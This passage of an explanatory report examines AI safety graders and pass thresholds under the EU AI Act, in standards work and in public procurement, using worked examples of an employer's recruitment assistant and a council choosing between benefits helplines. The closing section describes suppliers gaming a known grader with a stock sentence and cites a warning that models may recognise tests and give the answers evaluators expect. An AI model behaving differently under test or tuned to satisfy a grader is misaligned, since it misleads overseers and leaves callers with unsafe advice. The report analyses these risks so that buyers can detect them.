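A large employer then buys the assistant and runs the provider's grader on 1,000 summaries of its own applicants. The grader flags 34, of which 22 contain remarks about career gaps. The employer's recruiters consider such remarks fair and label them safe, and once retuned on those labels, the grader flags only the other 12. The employer announces that its assistant has passed safety testing with a flag rate of 1.2%, which would meet even the stricter threshold of 12.

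The new result of 1.2% doesn't alter the provider's conformity assessment, and the employer can't present it as part of that assessment. The assessment covered the assistant as the provider tested it, and the employer has changed only its grader. The earlier figure of 3.4% matters more to the provider, which must collect and review evidence of how its system performs in use. That figure suggests that the assistant does worse on this employer's applicants than on the provider's test items.

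Under Article 26, the employer, as a deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and keep its logs. The article doesn't require the employer to run a safety grader or forbid it to tune one. But if the employer has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Twenty-two remarks that could disadvantage mothers might well be such a reason, since the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Even after retuning the grader, the employer still knows what the first run found. Discrimination law also applies, regardless of what either grader flags.

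Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A grader used only for testing is not part of the assistant, so retuning it is not a substantial modification.

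The answer could change if the same grader is also used to withhold flagged summaries from recruiters. The grader is then probably part of the system, and the employer's retuning would let through 22 more summaries in every thousand. If the provider hadn't planned for that change, the employer could become the provider and have to assess the assistant's conformity itself.

The provider can reduce this uncertainty by deciding in advance what customers may change. For example, it could specify in its original assessment that customers may make the filter stricter but not more lenient. An employer that tightened the filter would then stay a deployer, while one that loosened it would risk becoming a provider.

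The European Parliament and Council also strengthened the duty to help a customer that becomes the new provider. The original provider must share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Companies that supply components or tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. This rule exempts tools released publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models, so a provider that built its filter with open-source software couldn't use the rule to demand help.

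### One finished standard

Harmonised standards are European standards, written at the Commission's request, that are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into something a provider can follow. Under Article 40, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to such a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use one, but those that don't must prove compliance some other way.

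The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes delays to the standards for high-risk AI. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, while the rest were still under development. A standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference also appears in the Official Journal.

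The finished standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), lists a clause on verification and validation and another on changes to AI systems in its table of contents, but none on numerical thresholds or automated graders. The draft defines quality objectives as measurable goals that the provider sets.

Its definitions could still help an auditor. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets specified requirements, while validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The employer's 1.2% could be used to verify that the assistant meets the employer's own rule. Validation would require evidence that the rule is suitable for hiring, including how it treats career gaps. The draft's suggestions for verifying risks to fundamental rights include consulting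 people who may be affected and having independent experts review the work. Either would involve outsiders in a decision that the employer's recruiters made alone.

Providers therefore have no final standard that sets a pass mark, test method or rules for tuned graders. The standards in development might supply some of these, but committees can change the drafts before publishing them. Companies that will have to comply sit on those committees, so a common threshold could also be negotiated. However, competitors and other outsiders would take part in the negotiation, so no single company's preferences would determine the result.

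### What happened with breast implants

European medical-device law has relied on notified bodies for decades, and they can miss serious fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it didn't examine the implants or PIP's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

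In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general legal obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A body could therefore follow the required procedure and still miss fraud. An assessor who reads a provider's documentation without running the grader on fresh outputs would take a similar risk.

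The PIP case increased scrutiny of all notified bodies, though it doesn't by itself show that they applied the law unevenly, because PIP deceived its assessor. In a 2013 regulation, the Commission acknowledged that notified bodies had come to differ in competence and strictness. It introduced joint assessments, in which officials from the Commission and other member states join the national authority when it inspects a notified body. That year the Commission also recommended unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every three years. The EU kept joint assessments in its 2017 law on medical devices.

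This history matters for AI because bodies that assess medical devices may also assess the AI inside them. The European Parliament and Council gave these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The Act provides for a coordination group of notified bodies, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. However, the Act's designation procedure does not routinely include joint assessments.

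Inspecting the bodies together would help align their methods, but it wouldn't reveal how each one judges a borderline grader. To find out, the Commission could send every notified body the same technical file, including the tuned grader and its outputs, and compare their decisions. If only half of them accepted the file, providers would have a reason to shop around. Recruitment tools would need a different check, because no notified body assesses them.

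### One threshold for each purpose?

It makes sense for thresholds to differ between hospitals and recruiters, because a wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a clumsy sentence in a CV summary is usually far less harmful. This is a much weaker reason for setting different thresholds for two recruitment assistants that do the same job for the same kind of employer. Article 9 requires a threshold to suit the intended purpose, and one threshold for all CV-sorting tools could do that.

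The Commission could set such a threshold itself. Article 41 lets it adopt common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, so the dispute is probably over the second condition. A provider may depart from a common specification if it can justify a solution that is at least equivalent. The hospital could therefore argue against following a disclaimer rule while other providers kept it.

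EU law already sets numerical performance limits for some medical tests. Common specifications for HIV screening tests require manufacturers to test samples from at least 5,000 blood donors and achieve a specificity of at least 99.5%. The specificity requirement works because laboratories can use other tests to establish whether a sample is positive. A panel would have more trouble agreeing on which remarks about a career gap are unsafe, so a single figure for recruitment graders could give a false impression of precision.

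A standard could make tuned graders easier to compare without fixing one decision line for every use. It could require a provider to:

- Fix the safety policy, labels, grader version and cut-off before the test, and keep the results of failed runs as well as successful ones.
- Run the grader on an anchor set made for that purpose, and reach a minimum sensitivity for each serious kind of harm. To show a sensitivity of at least 80% with a 95% interval, a grader would have to catch 17 unsafe examples of that kind without missing any.
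- List each departure from a default policy, with a reason based on the intended purpose. "Our recruiters don't mind" would not be enough to allow remarks about career gaps.
- State which settings customers may change, and repeat the test at the most lenient setting they are allowed to use.

These requirements would apply to the provider, so the employer could still retune a grader used only for its own tests. The standard could address this by having providers name a grader for monitoring in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. The employer could keep its own grader and its 1.2% figure, but it would also have to keep running the provider's grader and respond to the 3.4% figure.

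## What a buyer can and cannot infer from a pass

The EU's testing rules probably don't cover a helpline that only explains benefit rules to callers, so a council buying one has to judge suppliers' test reports for itself. Suppose it receives bids from two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each with an outside testing firm's report that the helpline passed. Alder's own grader flagged 1.9% of its helpline's replies as unsafe, below the 2% limit for a pass. A reference grader that Birch doesn't control flagged 3% of the replies from Birch's helpline, below a limit of 4%.

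Alder's helpline looks safer, but the council could draw three conclusions from a pass, each of which needs different evidence: that the helpline suits the people in the test, that it will suit the council's own callers, or that it is safer than the rival.

### Does it suit the setting of the test?

Alder tested its helpline for an advice charity, whose trained advisers read each reply before they speak to the caller. The advisers also labelled the replies that Alder used to tune its grader. They accepted replies that left out the deadline for challenging a benefits decision, because they always mention the deadline themselves.

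To conclude that the helpline suits the charity, a reader needs to know that the safety policy fits the charity's work, that the test questions resemble its callers' questions, and that the grader reproduces its advisers' judgements. Suppose Alder's report covers all of this. The advisers labelled replies in March, Alder froze the grader in April, and the testing firm ran it in May on replies to 1,000 new questions from callers. The grader caught 46 of the 50 unsafe replies in a labelled set that Alder had kept out of the tuning, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 81 to 98%.

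That is good evidence for the charity. Local tuning improved it, because a general grader might have flagged many replies for leaving out the deadline, which advisers are supposed to mention. The charity should still listen to a few calls, because the test didn't check whether advisers mention it.

### Will it suit the council's callers?

Alder's labels were right for the charity but are wrong for the council, because the council's callers will read the replies without an adviser to add the deadline. Someone who misses it could lose months of income.

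Birch's reference grader does flag a missing deadline, but Birch's test questions may differ from the ones the council receives. If the report breaks the results down by kind of question, the council can adjust for this:

expected flagged rate = sum of (share of the council's questions of each kind × flagged rate for that kind)

Suppose Birch's test had 900 routine questions, with 18 replies flagged (2%), and 100 questions from people in a crisis such as an eviction, with 12 flagged (12%). If a quarter of the council's callers are in crisis, the expected flag rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 12%, or 4.5%, and Birch's helpline would fail its own 4% pass mark.

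This estimate is rough because it rests on only 100 crisis questions. The 95% interval for the 12% figure runs from 6 to 20%, so the council's expected rate could be from about 3.1 to 6.5%. The calculation also assumes that people in crisis ask the council much the same things as in Birch's test. The council would learn more by testing each helpline on several hundred of its own past questions, with personal details removed.

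### Is it safer than the other bid?

To rank the bids, the council needs results from one grader on both helplines' replies to the same questions. Suppose that both companies used the same 1,000 questions, and that Alder lets Birch's testing firm run the reference grader on Alder's stored replies. The table shows two possible results, both consistent with Alder's report.

| Alder's 1,000 replies | Few missing deadlines | Many missing deadlines |
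|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both graders | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged only by Alder's grader | 7 | 7 |
| Flagged only by the reference grader | 8 | 33 |
| Rate under Alder's grader | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Rate under the reference grader | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Birch's rate under the reference grader | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Bid with the lower reference rate | Alder | Birch |

The bids would tie if the reference grader flagged 18 replies that Alder's grader had passed. Alder's report can't show whether the number is above or below 18, because the charity's advisers counted replies with a missing deadline as safe. In both columns, Alder's pass is still sound evidence for the charity.

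Knowing that both helplines passed doesn't help a buyer compare them, because their limits for passing also differ. Birch's 3% would exceed Alder's 2% limit, and Alder's 4.5% in the right-hand column would exceed Birch's 4% limit.

Even with a shared grader, 1,000 replies from each helpline may be too few. If the reference rates are 2% and 3%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points in Birch's favour to 2.4 points in Alder's. The usual formula for the number of replies needed from each system, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, is:

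n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 2% and 3%, this gives about 3,800. Somewhat fewer might be enough when both helplines answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for any system. People also need to check the reference grader's errors on each helpline.

### What to request before ranking

The council should ask both companies for the following before it ranks them:

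- The safety policy, so that it can look for rules that don't fit its callers, such as Alder's rule on deadlines.
- The source and date of the labels, including who employed the labellers. Labels that predate a change in the benefit rules may approve advice that is now wrong.
- The exact version of the grader, with its cut-off and any stored examples.
- Results on shared items, meaning both helplines' replies to the same questions under the same grader.
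- The pass mark and the date on which the company set it.
- The results of every test the company commissioned on this version, including any that it failed.

The last request matters because a company can pay for several tests and submit only the best result. Suppose a helpline's true flagged rate is 2.2% and the limit is 2%. The helpline has a little under a 40% chance of passing one test of 1,000 replies, but about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three.

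A company may have a decent reason to refuse some of these requests. The charity's labelled replies, for example, might contain callers' private details. If the council can get only one thing, it should insist on the shared results, because it can't rank the bids without them.

The testing firms have interests of their own, since in this example each firm's client is the company whose helpline it tested. Published advice from such firms needs similar caution. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* contrasts AI with cars, where buyers can look up crash ratings from organisations with no stake in the sale, and argues that AI buyers typically have no independent way to verify a supplier's claims. That description fits the council's position well. However, Resaro, which led the work, sells AI testing and uses the publication to promote its own testing framework,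 and a testing firm could be expected to recommend more testing.

### What purchasing rules demand

Governments have begun to write rules and guidance for buying AI. The main American, European and British examples get suppliers to disclose more about their tests, but none requires competing bidders to use the same grader.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, sets rules for federal agencies buying large language models. The rules cover truthfulness and political neutrality, not safety in general. Agencies must request an acceptable-use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a card describing the model, system or data. They may also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests, with the methods and benchmark scores.

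An agency can use these disclosures to rank offers if the tender lists them among its evaluation factors. But if one supplier tests its model with pairs of political prompts and another uses ambiguous factual questions, the agency can't compare their scores. The memorandum is still in force in December 2026 and lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, has gone further by issuing an AI clause for new contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it applies even before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots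 and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

The clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. An agency could use that right to run the same test on several suppliers' products. However, the right comes with the contract, so an agency that wants results before choosing a supplier has to arrange a trial. Zava recommends that private buyers try out the same kind of access during a pilot.

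A pass also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. Under GSA's clause, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government test a replacement alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report a change that weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, so the report could come after the change has reached users.

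GSA's final wording still leaves some criteria vague. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must, on request, document their testing methods for "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has cut the list of those principles from the clause. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that ideological content could mean "very different things to different people".

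Public buyers in Europe can already write the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) into their contracts, even though the EU has postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems. The clauses are a working document, and the Commission notes that they don't reflect an official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding and dates their publication to 5 March 2025. That version appears to be the latest as of December 2026.

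The model clauses repeat the AI Act's requirement that metrics and thresholds be chosen before the test, but they explicitly let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A buyer can require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's own environment, which would help the council check whether a helpline suits its callers. But the supplier does not have to hand over its test records until delivery, after the council has chosen between the bids.

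A simple benefits helpline would probably come under the light version for AI that isn't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells points out that this version has no default terms on conformity assessment or audit, so buyers must choose which clauses to use and which standards to cite. A council that knows little about AI testing could easily leave out the terms it most needs.

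British guidance requires even less. The UK Government's *PPN 017*, a procurement policy note, offers optional questions about suppliers' use of AI for buyers to include in tenders "for information only". A council that wants to score test methods therefore has to write its own criteria. The cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers systems that departments buy as well as those they build. It advises teams to record performance targets at the start of a project, which would at least show when they set the pass mark. But it describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and lets departments tailor it, so two departments could follow it faithfully and set different targets.

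### One grader for every bid

The council could avoid depending on the companies' graders by building its own. It would send both helplines the same questions and remove the companies' names from the replies. Its benefits advisers would label a sample of replies from each helpline. The council would tune a grader on some of those labels and use the rest to check the grader's errors on each helpline. The grader would then score all the replies.

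Suppose the council's grader flags 4.1% of Alder's replies and 2.7% of Birch's. If the grader's errors are similar on both and the sample is large enough, Birch's helpline is safer by the council's standard. The council can't compare the 4.1% with the 1.9% in Alder's report, or with another council's results. A neighbouring council whose advisers speak to every caller could tune a grader that accepts replies that omit deadlines. Alder might rank first there, and each council's ranking would be correct for its own callers.

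A buyer has less reason than a bidder to want a particular helpline to pass, but it isn't neutral. The council's managers may prefer the cheaper bid, or the supplier they already know. They may also be less keen than callers to have the helpline explain how to challenge the council's decisions. The advisers should therefore label replies before anyone sees the prices, and a welfare-rights group could review the policy.

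The grader may also have to withstand a legal challenge, because the council would be using AI to evaluate bids. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that no US federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may do this. A losing bidder could reasonably ask how often the grader misjudged its replies. If the result is close, the council should have people check the verdicts that decided it.

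The grader needs maintenance too. Zava notes that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A council whose grader ran on that model would have had to build a new grader in that time and run both graders on the same stored replies. Otherwise, it couldn't have compared later results with earlier ones.

### What common testing costs suppliers

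A separate test for every buyer would be hardest on small suppliers. If each test takes an engineer two days, a company that bids to 40 councils needs 80 working days, or about four months. Partnership on AI and Resaro similarly say that large organisations deploying AI can afford bespoke tests, while small ones typically can't. Buyers can't always reduce the work by inviting fewer companies. The Government Commercial Agency, which runs a British purchasing system for AI, warns that excluding eligible suppliers from a competition could breach procurement regulations.

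Councils could reduce suppliers' work by sharing the replies instead of the grader. Each supplier would answer one large set of questions, and every council would grade the stored replies by its own standard. A supplier would then do two days' work instead of 80, unless it released a new version. The councils could also run one reference grader on the same replies to get figures they could compare.

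A further problem for small suppliers that build on another company's model is that they don't control how it was trained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints about an earlier draft of GSA's clause, including one from a trade coalition that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". That is a good argument against making a small firm liable for everything the underlying model does, but a weaker one against testing the finished helpline, because callers receive the same bad advice whoever trained the model, and the firm can add a filter, change the model's instructions or choose another model.

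### Secret labels and a grader that everyone knows

If the council shows bidders its labels in advance, they can adjust their helplines to match, but if it never shows them any, they can't tell whether they lost because it mislabelled their replies. An early draft of the federal clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require the government to disclose its test data or methods. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that commenters at GSA's July 2026 public session on a later draft objected to undisclosed benchmarks because failing them could lead to suspension or uncapped liability.

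Like the organiser of an anchor set, a council could largely address both concerns by keeping its questions and labels secret until the round ends and then writing new ones. It would publish the safety policy and a few worked examples with the tender, and once the round is over it would let each bidder challenge the verdicts on its own flagged replies.

New questions don't fully protect a grader that a large buyer uses year after year, because suppliers that have bid before will know roughly what it flags. Suppose they discover that the council's grader passes almost any reply containing the words "you can challenge this decision by the deadline in your letter". A supplier could add that sentence to every reply and cut its flagged rate from 3% to 1%, but a caller who had lost the letter would be no better off. If many councils adopted the same grader, the sentence would soon appear in every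 supplier's replies.

The underlying model might also behave differently in a test without anyone planning it. Alston & Bird's summary of the July session includes a warning that models may recognise a test and give the answers evaluators expect. The council can make this less likely by sending its questions through the public version of the helpline, mixed in with ordinary calls. It should also have advisers regularly read a random sample of the replies its grader passed, because the flagged rate can fall without the helpline becoming safer if the model has only learned what the grader accepts.
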